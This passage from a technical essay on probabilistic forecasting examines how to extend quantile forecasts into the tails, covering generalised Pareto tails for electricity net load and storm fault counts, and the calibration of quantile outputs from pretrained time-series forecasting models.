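One way to turn such regressions into a distribution without a named formula is to estimate all 99 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99, join them with straight lines and continue the first and last lines until the CDF reaches 0 and 1. This seems to avoid choosing bounds, but it sets them implicitly. Above the 0.99 quantile, the CDF is

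F(y) = 0.99 + 0.01·(y − q₉₉)/(q₉₉ − q₉₈)

This reaches 1 at y = 2q₉₉ − q₉₈, so the upper bound is as far above the 0.99 quantile as the 0.98 quantile is below it. By the same argument, the lower bound is 2q₁ − q₂.

Suppose that inflation is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles are then 5.58% and 5.99%, and extending the line through them puts the upper bound at 6.40%. Inflation has a 0.47% chance of exceeding 6.40%, so the bound excludes almost half of the probability above the 0.99 quantile. This happens because the extended line gives the last 1% of probability the same density as the 1% before it, whereas the true density keeps falling and the tail reaches further. The error would be smaller with thinner-than-normal tails and larger with heavier ones.

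One advantage over a single bound for every forecast is that these bounds move with the predictors. But they depend on the difference between two imprecise quantiles. If the estimated 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles happen to be nearly equal, the distribution ends almost immediately above them. The estimates are imprecise because only seven or eight of the 756 monthly outcomes in the 63 years of data would lie above the 0.99 quantile, and 12-month inflation rates in neighbouring months share 11 months of price changes.

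A coarse grid makes the bound much too low. In general, the remaining probability is 1 − τₖ, and the last line reaches 1 at

qₖ + (1 − τₖ)·(qₖ − qₖ₋₁)/(τₖ − τₖ₋₁)

For the invented patient with an average wait of 60 minutes, whose top two quantiles are 113.8 minutes at level 0.85 and 179.7 at 0.95, the bound would be 213 minutes. About 2.9% of such patients wait longer than that, but this method gives those waits zero probability. The 14-hour bound in the hospital example had the opposite effect and made long waits much too likely.

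Central banks often discuss average inflation over a calendar year, and separate distributions for each month aren't enough to forecast its distribution. If the forecast for each of 12 months has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of their average is 0.29 points when the months are independent and 1 point when they move together perfectly. Mogliani and Odendahl use past forecasts to estimate how the months move together. They record the quantile level at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, calculate how these levels correlate across forecast horizons, and use the correlations to draw values for all the months together. This gave significantly better forecasts of annual average inflation than treating the months as independent, particularly in the tails.

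### Tests on later data

Most of the results on two peaks come from models fitted to the whole sample. For a fairer test, Mitchell and colleagues re-estimated the models each quarter and forecast growth from 1993 to 2015. The table compares each method with the skewed t. A CRPS ratio below 1 or a positive difference in log score means the method did better than the skewed t on that measure.

| Method | CRPS ratio, quarter / year ahead | Log score difference, quarter / year ahead |
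|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 19 quantiles | 0.99 / 0.99 | −0.23 / −0.03 |
| Same, with coefficients shrunk towards zero | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

None of the differences in average scores is statistically significant. The uniform method's poor log score one quarter ahead comes mostly from the financial crisis, when it gave the actual outcomes too little probability. Shrinking the coefficients, which limits how far the noisy quantile lines can tilt, removed this weakness. That supports some kind of smoothing, though it can be done in the regressions instead of the final distribution.

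A test rejected the skewed t's coverage over the whole distribution at both horizons. Adrian and colleagues had found that coverage was good at the low quantiles and worse in the centre. The weakness in the centre matters less if the purpose is to measure growth at risk.

Including financial conditions also helps only modestly on these scores. Adding the index as a predictor alongside current growth lowered the skewed t's CRPS one quarter ahead from 1.32 to 1.27 points, but raised it from 0.96 to 0.98 one year ahead. The CRPS is insensitive to the far tail, so this doesn't rule out a larger benefit there. Still, *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, by Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, also reports that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, give limited advance information about the lower tail, and that borrowing outside the financial sector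 gave an earlier signal.

### Simpler models of changing volatility

The example with two normal distributions suggests that a model may not need quantile regression to produce a volatile lower tail. Adrian and colleagues tested this with a model in which growth is normal but its mean and variance both depend on the predictors:

growth = c₀ + c₁x + σε, ln σ² = d₀ + d₁x

Here ε is a standard normal error, and x is current growth and financial conditions. The model reproduced the main pattern of a stable upper tail and a lower tail that moves with financial conditions. Its forecasts were only slightly less accurate than the quantile method's. Mitchell and colleagues report that Carriero, Clark and Marcellino make a similar case for larger models with changing volatility, whose symmetric forecasts can explain the same facts. With so few recessions in the data, it is hard to tell a skewed forecast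 from a symmetric one that moves down as it widens.

Recent international results are inconclusive. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 19 quantiles of growth in 18 countries from 2010 to 2023. It compares linear quantile regressions whose coefficients drift over time with a tree-based quantile model that includes changing volatility. It also combines these models' forecasts, using weights that vary by quantile level and over time. The scores below are CRPS relative to the tree-based model.

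| Method | Quarterly growth | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Best single linear quantile model | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Combination, each country separately | 1.030 | 0.897 |
| Combination, countries together | 0.925 | 0.757 |

The joint combination did best on both measures, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the outcome and the period. For quarterly growth, the linear models beat the tree-based one for most of the 2010s, then lost their lead during the pandemic. By 2023, their scores for the United States were 20% to 33% worse. Every method suddenly became less accurate in 2020. These scores use only quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95, so they don't test assumptions about the tails beyond that range.

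Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a combined forecast of US inflation. It had the best overall score for quarterly inflation through most of the test, though some single models did about as well when the score emphasized low inflation. But the test covers only 23 quarters and ends in 2019, before the surge in inflation, which a forecast of inflation at risk should help anticipate.

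## Power-grid faults and electricity demand: tails for extreme values

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators pay for reserve, spare capacity that can respond when a forecast is wrong. Another megawatt of reserve is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a megawatt of reserve costs £10 an hour, and each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs £10,000. The operator should then buy reserve until the chance of running short falls to 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Browell and Fasiolo put this ratio at 0.01% to 0.25% in practice, equivalent to running short for about an hour to a day per year.

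The hospital regressions stopped at the 0.95 quantile and the COVID-19 forecasts at 0.99, so neither grid reaches these probabilities. Adding more extreme levels doesn't help, because so few observations lie that far into the tail. Four years of half-hourly data contain about 70,000 values, of which only seven would be beyond a 0.01% quantile, and several of those could come from the same afternoon. To estimate such a quantile, a forecaster has to assume a formula for the tail.

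### The generalised Pareto distribution

Choose a high threshold u and look only at outcomes above it. The excess is the amount by which an outcome is above u. Under the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or exp(−z/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ is in the units of the outcome, and doubling it doubles every excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail dies away:

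- With ξ = 0, the tail is exponential.
- With ξ above 0, the tail is heavy, and far out it behaves like a Pareto distribution with tail index 1/ξ. The variance is infinite from ξ = 0.5 and the mean from ξ = 1.
- With ξ below 0, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ. At ξ = −1 it is uniform, like the top interval of the constructed hospital distributions.

The argument for this formula starts with what happens when the threshold rises by v. Among outcomes that are still above it, the chance of a further excess of more than z is

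P(excess > v + z) / P(excess > v) = (1 + ξz/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ)

This is the same formula with the same shape and a new scale, σ + ξv. In the mid-1970s, James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved that for most standard continuous distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The generalised Pareto is the only family that keeps its form when the threshold rises further, as any limit must.

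The theorem gives no rule for how high the threshold must be. The shape for log-normal excesses, for example, approaches its limit of 0 very slowly. In the log-normal tail fitted earlier to the invented patient with an average wait of 60 minutes, the local shape falls only from about 0.16 at the 0.95 quantile to 0.14 at the 0.9995 quantile.

### Net load in 14 British regions

Net load is electricity consumption minus the output of small local generators, such as solar and wind farms, which the national operator sees only as lower demand. Browell and Fasiolo forecast it a day ahead for 14 regions of Great Britain. They developed their models on half-hourly data from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018. Local solar capacity grew from 3 to 13 gigawatts between 2014 and 2018.

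The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the mean net load as a sum of smooth curves for the time of day, temperature, wind, sunshine and other predictors.
2. Fit quantile regressions to the errors of that estimate.
3. Fit one generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above the highest reliable quantile, and another to the shortfalls below the lowest.

The threshold is therefore different in every half-hour. If q is the forecast 0.975 quantile and G is the CDF of the Pareto excess, the upper part of the distribution is

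F(y) = 0.975 + 0.025·G(y − q) for y above q

G is zero at q, so the CDF has no gap there, although the density can jump. Solving for y gives the quantile at any higher level τ:

q + (σ/ξ)·[((1 − τ)/0.025)^(−ξ) − 1]

The quantile at τ = 0.9995, which is exceeded about four hours a year, is 3.2σ above q if the shape is −0.1, 3.9σ if it is 0, and 4.8σ if it is 0.1.

Browell and Fasiolo decided where the tails should begin by running quantile regressions out to the 0.0005 and 0.9995 levels and finding the most extreme levels with reliable coverage. These were 0.025 and 0.975 in ten regions, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other four. Below the 0.01 level and above the 0.99 level, quantile regression alone had the wrong coverage in every region, while forecasts with Pareto tails were consistent with the right coverage.

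The researchers compared two kinds of Pareto tail. The static tail has a constant scale. In the conditional tail, the scale varies with wind speed, sunshine and expected net load, but the shape stays constant because a varying shape is much harder to estimate. A third, naive method takes quantiles of all past forecast errors, regardless of conditions. The table shows how much less reserve the conditional tail required, measured as the distance from the median to the chosen quantile.

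| Quantile level | Compared with past errors | Compared with static tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 18.0% less | 24.6% less |
| 0.0005 | 16.5% less | 13.9% less |
| 0.0025 | 16.5% less | 3.2% less |
| 0.9975 | 19.8% less | 0.8% less |
| 0.9995 | 22.9% less | 5.3% less |
| 0.9999 | 25.8% less | 10.8% less |

At the 0.0025 and 0.9975 levels, a static tail would save nearly as much reserve over past errors as one with a varying scale. The varying scale saves much more only at more extreme levels, where there is little data to test it. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so fewer than two per region should fall beyond a 0.01% quantile, and no test on 2018 could confirm that the smaller reserve was still sufficient. At the 0.0001 level, the static tail required about 9% more reserve than past errors, so a Pareto tail doesn't necessarily reduce the reserve.

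A more convincing benefit is that the conditional tail moves reserve to the riskier hours. At the four low levels tested, it required less reserve than the static tail in 56% to 81% of half-hours and more in the rest. In one example from a region with a lot of solar power, the extra reserve came around midday, when solar output was most uncertain.

### Too few extremes in California

California's grid operator began using quantile regression for some of its reserve requirements in February 2023, at the 0.025 and 0.975 levels and without a Pareto tail. The operator's market monitors replicated the method. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, reports that each regression covered one hour of the day and used 180 days of data, with weekdays and weekends modeled separately. This left about 514 weekday observations, with only about 13 beyond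 the target quantile, and 205 weekend observations, with about 5 beyond it. In the main 15-minute model, 35% of the coefficients were distinguishable from zero. The forecasts were about as good as plain percentiles of past errors, and Jeong recommended that the operator consider returning to those percentiles while it developed a better method.

Even so, the operator also chose quantile regression for its day-ahead reserves. ESIG (2024), an energy-systems group, describes requirements set at the same two levels. Training slides from California ISO (2025) still show a two-stage quantile regression.

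A Pareto tail wouldn't fix this shortage of data. With k independent excesses, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the true shape is 0, the standard error is 0.28 with 13 excesses and 0.45 with 5. Jeong's suggestion of pooling the hours is more promising. Browell and Fasiolo fitted all hours together, with the time of day as a predictor, which gives roughly 1,750 excesses per region above a 0.975 quantile. Neighbouring half-hours are not independent, but the pooled excesses still provide far more information.

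### Counting faults in storms

Daily counts of power-line faults are right-skewed, with few on most days and many in a storm. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, forecast these counts up to four days ahead for Scottish Power Energy Networks, which serves parts of Scotland, Wales and north-west England. Forecasting faults on individual circuits proved too difficult. Exposed circuits had more faults overall, but in severe weather high totals came from many circuits with a few faults each. The researchers therefore forecast totals for ten districts, each with several hundred circuits.

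A continuous formula doesn't suit a count, so they used a discrete version of the generalised Pareto distribution. On a day that reaches the threshold u, the probability of exactly u + k faults is

G(k + 1) − G(k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the same as drawing a continuous excess and rounding it down. With a scale of 2.5, the chance of exceeding the threshold by at least ten faults is 1.8% if the shape is 0 and 7.2% if it is 0.3.

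Below the threshold, the model uses straight lines to join the quantiles at the 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5 levels and at the level where the tail begins. The scale of the tail depends on the weather, usually wind or rain. Maia and colleagues tried several starting levels for the tail and kept the one that best forecast years left out of the fitting. The chosen levels ranged from 0.75 in Merseyside to 0.90 in five districts, much lower than the level used for net load. With about 5,100 days of data, a level of 0.90 leaves about 510 days for the tail, while 0.975 would leave only 128.

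They also tested the method on simulated counts whose true quantiles they knew. The table shows the root mean squared errors in 1,000 simulations with a tail shape of 0.3.

| Level | Average true quantile | Quantiles with Pareto tail | Quantile regression alone | One formula for all counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 21.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
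| 0.999 | 38.8 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 25.1 |
| 0.9999 | 73.3 | 12.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

The single formula, a discrete distribution designed to cover both ordinary and extreme counts, performs best at the median and poorly in the tail. Its parameters have to fit every day at once, as did those of the named distributions that gave poor bounds for supercomputer queues. But the simulation gave the Pareto tail an advantage, because the simulated data had a Pareto tail and the model was given the point where it began.

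Changing where the tail began by up to 0.05 either way made little difference to the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles. The 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles became much less accurate when the tail began too high, because few excesses remained. When it began too low, ordinary days distorted the fit. No starting level avoids both problems, and testing different starting levels on data left out of the fitting seems a sensible way to find a compromise.

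For the real data, the researchers used 14 years of records and left out one year at a time. They converted each forecast into probabilities of a green, amber or red day, using thresholds set for each district. One measure was the chance that the model gives a higher probability of, for example, red to a day that turned out red than to a day that didn't. Including a Pareto tail in the model raised the average of this measure over the three colours in nine of the ten districts. The mean over districts rose from 0.79 to 0.81, with the largest gain in Merseyside (0.64 to 0.70) and a small loss in Mid Cheshire. The accuracy of the probabilities also improved in most districts.

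These gains are modest and probably slightly overstated, because the same 14 years of data were used to choose the starting levels and to report the results. Red days are rare, so even 14 years of data provide little information about the 0.999 quantile. The fault records are also somewhat noisy because staff log a fault when they discover it, which can be days after the storm.

A live forecast also depends on the weather forecast. Maia and colleagues ran the fault model on 51 weather forecasts and took a weighted average of the resulting quantiles. If only a few of the 51 include a severe storm, averaging quantiles can understate the small chance of a very bad day. Averaging probabilities would be better here by the argument Howerton and colleagues made about epidemic forecasts, because the weather forecasts represent different ways the week could go. Still, coverage on the windiest fifth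 of days was good in most districts.

The network displays a red warning when the chance of a red day is above 20%. That is the right cut-off if missing a red day is four times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers tried the forecasts from October 2024 and reported that they helped them prepare for storms and shortened power cuts, but the study gives no figures for this.

### Six tails from the same quantiles

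A simpler choice is to assume an exponential tail. In *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2020) did this for road-surface temperatures in Britain, where the chance of falling below 0°C helps determine when to grit the roads. They joined the forecast quantiles with straight lines and added an exponential tail at each end. In 200 test forecasts, the 95% intervals contained 94.7% of temperatures. This coverage is good, but it doesn't test the shape of the tails beyond the intervals.

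The example of the invented patient shows how much the choice of tail can matter. The patient's true wait is exponential with a mean of 60 minutes, and its 0.85 and 0.95 quantiles are 113.8 and 179.7 minutes. An exponential tail through both quantiles has a scale of (179.7 − 113.8)/ln 3 = 60 minutes, which matches the true mean. The normal and log-normal tails below also pass through both quantiles, as in the COVID-19 method. All six tails start at 179.7 minutes and cover the remaining 5% of the probability.

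| Tail | Chance of over 240 minutes | Chance of over 360 minutes | 0.9995 quantile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the truth) | 1.83% | 0.25% | 456 |
| Normal | 1.39% | 0.05% | 358 |
| Log-normal | 2.1% | 0.5% | 618 |
| Pareto, shape 0.3, scale 60 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 776 |
| Pareto, shape −0.1, scale 66 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 423 |
| Uniform up to 840 minutes | 4.5% | 3.6% | 833 |

Excluding the uniform, the tails give similar probabilities of exceeding 240 minutes, but their probabilities of exceeding 360 minutes differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who needed the 0.9995 quantile would get between 358 and 776 minutes, depending on the choice among these tails.

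As with the upper bound for hospital waits, the eleven forecast quantiles give no basis for choosing a tail, because all six distributions are identical up to 179.7 minutes. The CRPS is little help either, because replacing the true tail with the Pareto of shape 0.3 adds only about 0.003 minutes to an expected score of 30 minutes.

A better score wouldn't solve this completely. A score is proper if no forecast beats the true distribution on average. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) show that no proper score can reliably identify the tail index or the upper end point. Suppose we mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture has the heavier tail however small λ is, but its expected score is worse than the best possible by at most a constant times λ/(1 − λ), which approaches zero as λ does. Brehmer and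 Strokorb add that high quantiles are easier to assess, and these are usually what an operator needs.

Assessing them still takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients like the invented one, about 50 would wait longer than 179.7 minutes, which gives the estimated shape a standard error of 0.14. Shapes of 0 and 0.3 are then only about two standard errors apart. The expected number of waits over 360 minutes is 2.5 under the exponential and 5.9 under the heavier Pareto, and random variation could easily obscure that difference.

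Even a perfect forecast would do badly if it were checked only on the cases that turned out extreme. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, found that a standard model's 90% intervals for British electricity prices contained 89.3% of prices overall but only 6% of those above £200 per megawatt-hour. The 6% figure does not by itself show that the model fails in the tail, because the test selects hours when prices were unexpectedly high. If the price had the same distribution every hour and went above £200 in 1% of hours, a perfect 90% interval would miss every price above £200. A fairer check selects cases by what was known beforehand, as Maia and colleagues did with the windiest days.

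### When a hard bound is justified

The uniform tail is by far the worst in the table because it makes a wait of 14 hours as likely as a wait of three hours. Its bound of 840 minutes isn't the cause, since the Pareto tail with shape −0.1 and scale 66 also ends at 840 minutes and is close to the truth.

Physical limits are most useful when outcomes often come close to them. A wind farm can't produce more than its capacity and regularly gets near it in strong winds, so the forecast distribution should end at capacity. Waits and fault counts can't be negative, and many are at or near zero. Net load must also have a maximum, but it would be far above the forecast for an ordinary night, and the probability in the tail would have to become negligible well below it.

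A negative estimated shape also puts an upper limit on the fitted distribution. With a threshold of 179.7 minutes and a scale of 60, the limit is 780 minutes for a shape of −0.1 and 480 minutes for a shape of −0.2. With 50 excesses, chance alone could produce either estimate even if the true distribution has no upper limit. An analyst with no physical reason to expect a limit might do better to set a slightly negative shape to zero.

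The highest value on record isn't a physical limit either. In the British market that Agrawal and O'Sullivan studied, the highest price of the year rose from £260 in 2023 to £620 in 2025. Their quantile regression forest, which can't forecast a price above those in its training data, still covered 71% of the hours above £200, because similar spikes had happened before. A forecaster who had used the 2023 maximum as an upper bound would have assigned the £620 price zero probability.

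## Pretrained forecasting models that output a fixed set of quantiles

Hospitals, central banks and grid operators usually fit forecasting models to their own data. A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained once on a huge collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and shop sales. A hospital can then give the model its recent hourly figures and get a forecast for the next day without refitting it. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

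*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's latest model, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion observations. The model rescales each series, cuts it into blocks of 32 time steps and combines information across the blocks. For each future step, it outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9.

In a 2025 survey of these models by Perez-Diaz and colleagues, two-thirds gave only single numbers or named distributions. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 most models output quantiles at fixed levels. One reason is that a model meant for any series can hardly assume that one distribution formula fits them all. Another is speed. Amazon's original Chronos model drew random paths one step at a time, and its developers reported that the quantile versions were much faster and more accurate. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) also outputs quantiles,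 whereas earlier versions used a mixture of named distributions, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) explains.

| Model | Quantile levels |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 |
| TiRex | 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 |
| t0-alpha | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.01, then 0.05, 0.1, … 0.95, then 0.99 |

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) gives the quantile levels for Chronos-2. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) write in *Chronos-2* that they included the two extreme levels to cover rare events better. In forecasts of respiratory illness in 31 European countries, Chronos-2 had a better weighted interval score than the official combined forecast at horizons beyond one week.

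Accuracy rankings are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the tails. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, TimesFM-3 has the lowest CRPS of the released zero-shot models that Meyer and colleagues compare, less than half that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. But the benchmark approximates the CRPS from the nine quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.9, so two models with the same nine quantiles get the same score even if they imply different distributions for the highest tenth of outcomes.

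### Training one network at several levels

Koenker's regressions have a separate set of coefficients for each quantile level. A foundation model has one set of parameters and several outputs, and training minimizes the average pinball loss over all of them. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, average it over levels, series and time steps. For a single series with N observed steps and K levels, the loss is

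(1/NK) Σₜ Σₖ ρ(yₜ − qₜₖ; τₖ)

where qₜₖ is the forecast for step t at level τₖ, and ρ is the pinball loss at that level.

Suppose the network forecasts 10, 40 and 130 minutes at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the actual wait is 50. The three losses are 4, 5 and 8 minutes. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the first two forecasts and lower the third.

The relative weight of the quantile levels matters because the network's outputs share parameters, so improving one level can make another less accurate. The weights wouldn't matter if the network were flexible enough to get every quantile right. Meyer and colleagues weight each of their five levels by the part of the range from 0 to 1 that it represents, so the total approximates the CRPS. The 0.9 level represents everything from 0.825 to 1, but training doesn't reward the model for describing how outcomes above the 0.9 quantile are distributed.

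A series measured in millions would dominate this average, so developers first rescale each series by its own mean and standard deviation. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and t0-alpha then apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic further out. A value 10 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0, and one 100 above becomes 5.3, so a few enormous values can't dominate the training. As with logarithms, quantiles can be converted back to the original scale without correction.

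A quantile regression line with an intercept is guaranteed to have about a share τ of the sample it was fitted to below it. The joint method loses this guarantee. A foundation model can have a similar property only across its training collection as a whole, which doesn't include a new hospital's waits. The hospital has to check whether 90% of its waits fall below the forecast 0.9 quantile.

### Networks that cannot cross

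Shared parameters don't prevent quantiles from crossing. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) reports crossing in Chronos-Bolt, the predecessor of Chronos-2. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, measured it in TimesFM-3, using simulated series from nine known processes. Quantiles almost never crossed in eight of them, but they crossed in 32% to 46% of forecast steps in the ninth, which simulates a product that sells in only 30% of periods. The true quantiles of that product's sales are zero at every level from 0.1 to 0.7, so even a tiny error can put neighbouring forecasts in the wrong order. Such crossings are probably tiny, and sorting the forecasts repairs them.

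The t0 models avoid crossing by design. The network predicts the lowest quantile directly and then predicts the gap to each higher one. To keep the gaps positive, it passes each raw output r through a function called softplus:

next quantile = previous quantile + ln(1 + eʳ)

A raw output of 2 gives a gap of 2.13, and a raw output of −6 gives a gap of 0.002. The logarithm is positive for any raw output r, so the quantiles cannot cross, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

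This design can make the gap between two quantiles negligible, but not zero. A program that detects a point mass at zero by looking for repeated quantiles, as *distfromq* does, would therefore need to round the quantiles first. The design also guarantees only that the quantiles are in the right order, so they can still all be far too low.

### The highest tenth

A grid of quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves out the upper tail, which is often the most important part of a right-skewed distribution. If patients' waits are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 minutes, the 0.9 quantile is 138 minutes, and the tenth of patients who wait longer than that wait 198 minutes on average. They account for a third of all the minutes spent waiting.

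Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that, in general, a finite grid fixes the CDF at only a few points, and infinitely many distributions pass through them. For example, two distributions of waiting times can have the same nine quantiles and differ only in the highest tenth. If everyone in that tenth waits 140 minutes in the first distribution, but half of them wait 10 hours in the second, the means differ by 23 minutes.

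The researchers describe three ways to rebuild a distribution from a grid:

1. Choose a named distribution and solve for its parameters. Two quantiles determine a normal or log-normal distribution.
2. Choose a named distribution and find the parameters that bring its quantiles closest to all the forecast ones, as Adrian and colleagues did for economic growth.
3. Join the quantiles with lines or curves and add a formula for each tail, such as a generalised Pareto distribution.

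The first method depends heavily on the chosen formula. The patient's true 0.99 quantile is 276 minutes, but it is 192 minutes in a normal distribution through the patient's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, and 486 in a log-normal through the same two points. The medians are also wrong, at 72 and 30 minutes respectively instead of 42, though a forecaster with nine quantiles would notice that error.

In the second method, Perez-Diaz and colleagues use that extra information by weighting each squared difference by f²/(τ(1 − τ)), where f is the fitted density at that quantile. Apart from the sample size, this weight is the inverse of the variance formula for a sample quantile, so the quantiles that a sample estimates most precisely get the most weight. For a right-skewed outcome, those are the low quantiles, so the fit may be worst in the upper tail.

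For levels below 0.01 or above 0.99, Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise retraining the model at those levels instead of extrapolating from a grid of 0.1 to 0.9. There is enough training data, since a trillion observations would include about 10 billion above their 0.99 quantiles. But the network would learn how tails usually behave across many series, and a particular hospital's tail may differ. Retraining also suits developers more than users, since training t0-alpha, a fairly small model, took 28 hours on four high-end processors.

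The missing tail also affects single-number forecasts. TimesFM-3 uses the median as its point forecast. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation of the rarely sold product, the median was close to zero, and a shop that stocked accordingly would have repeatedly run out. Averaging the nine quantiles instead removed nearly all of the bias. Averaging won't always work this well. In the exponential patient example, the average of nine exact quantiles is 52.8 minutes, 12% below the true mean, mainly because it leaves out the highest tenth of the distribution.

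### Measured coverage in the tails

When a user asks t0-alpha or TiRex for the 0.99 quantile, the standard software returns the 0.9 quantile. Meyer and colleagues tested this practice, known as clamping, against an exponential tail drawn through the two outermost quantiles. For t0-alpha's upper tail, the formula is

Q(τ) = Q(0.9) + [Q(0.9) − Q(0.75)]·ln(0.1/(1 − τ)) / ln(2.5)

For the invented patient, this gives the correct 0.99 quantile of 276 minutes, while clamping gives 138 minutes. The table shows coverage on 12 benchmark tasks. It also includes Chronos-2, which learned the extreme quantile levels in training, and Toto, which draws 256 random values from a fitted distribution.

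| Model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, clamped | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.798 |
| TiRex, clamped | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.947 | 0.984 | 0.744 |
| Toto | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.783 |

Clamping is clearly a bad choice, because about 11% of outcomes then exceed a forecast that only 1% should exceed. The exponential tails reduce this to 2.4%, compared with 1.6% for Chronos-2. Training at the extreme levels seems to help a little at the upper end, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues would expect. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size, design and training data, and it doesn't cover levels above 0.99.

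Averaging coverage over many series can also hide errors. An exponential tail is too short for a heavy-tailed series and too long for one with a natural maximum, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

Chronos-2 has good coverage at the extremes, but its 80% interval contained only 74% of outcomes. Ansari and colleagues compared it with other models that support extreme quantile levels, using two measures of the 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on several benchmarks, and Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons. They did not compare the narrower intervals, where Chronos-2 is weaker.

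### Errors that averages hide

Early results on calibration were encouraging. Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five foundation models and found them consistently better calibrated than two established methods, with no general tendency towards overconfidence. However, the "tails" in this research can be quantiles that are not very extreme. An earlier version of *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests the tails at levels 0.1 and 0.9, where models that were already overconfident became more so.

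*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is a larger study of 14 models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. Pooled over all forecast steps, the average gap between coverage and the stated level was 0.050 for TiRex, 0.064 for Chronos-2 and 0.074 for TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3. The gap was 0.147 for Sundial, which generates random paths, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The gaps were about 40% larger on average when calculated separately for each forecast step, because pooling lets forecasts that are too high an hour ahead offset ones that are too low a day ahead.

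For Chronos-2, the average error calculated this way fell from 0.102 at the median to 0.011 at the 0.99 level. An error of 0.011 is about as large as the 1% probability that an outcome should exceed the 0.99 quantile, so the fall does not show that the forecasts improve towards the tail. Some of the error at the 0.99 level is due to chance. The smallest datasets in this test have about 50 forecasts, and with 50 independent outcomes even a perfect 0.99 quantile would show an average error of 0.012.

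Calibration errors also depend on the size of the forecast. Small versions of Moirai and Chronos both looked well calibrated overall. But when Moirai predicted high pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, and when Chronos predicted slow traffic, 29% of speeds were above its 0.9 quantile.

Ebrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern for TimesFM-3. Its 80% intervals contained an average of 80% to 83% of outcomes across the nine processes, depending on the length of the history. For individual combinations of process and history length, the share ranged from 58% to 92%.

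A user can correct some of these errors without retraining, usually by measuring coverage on past forecasts and relabelling the levels. If 90% of past outcomes were at or below the forecast 0.95 quantile, it becomes the new 0.9 quantile. For Chronos-2 on a daily traffic dataset from Seattle, this raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. The same relabelling applies to every forecast, so it can't fix errors that depend on whether the forecast is high or low.

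The correction can also increase error beyond the grid. In a test on four models, the average error at the 0.99 level was 0.053 without correction. A common version of the method, fitted only at levels 0.1 to 0.9, increased the error to 0.106 because it treats every higher level like 0.9. A version that extends a smooth curve beyond the grid reduced the error to 0.027. Including the extreme levels in the fit gave the lowest error, 0.017, which is further evidence for learning the tail from data rather than extrapolating to it.

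### From hourly quantiles to a day's total

Like the weekly COVID-19 quantiles, separate quantiles for each hour don't show how the hours are related. So even perfectly accurate hourly quantiles don't determine the distribution of a day's total, or of the time when a queue first passes some limit.

Suppose in each of two hours an emergency department receives 4 patients with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.2. Every row of this table has the same hourly distributions and the same mean two-hour total, 16.8 patients.

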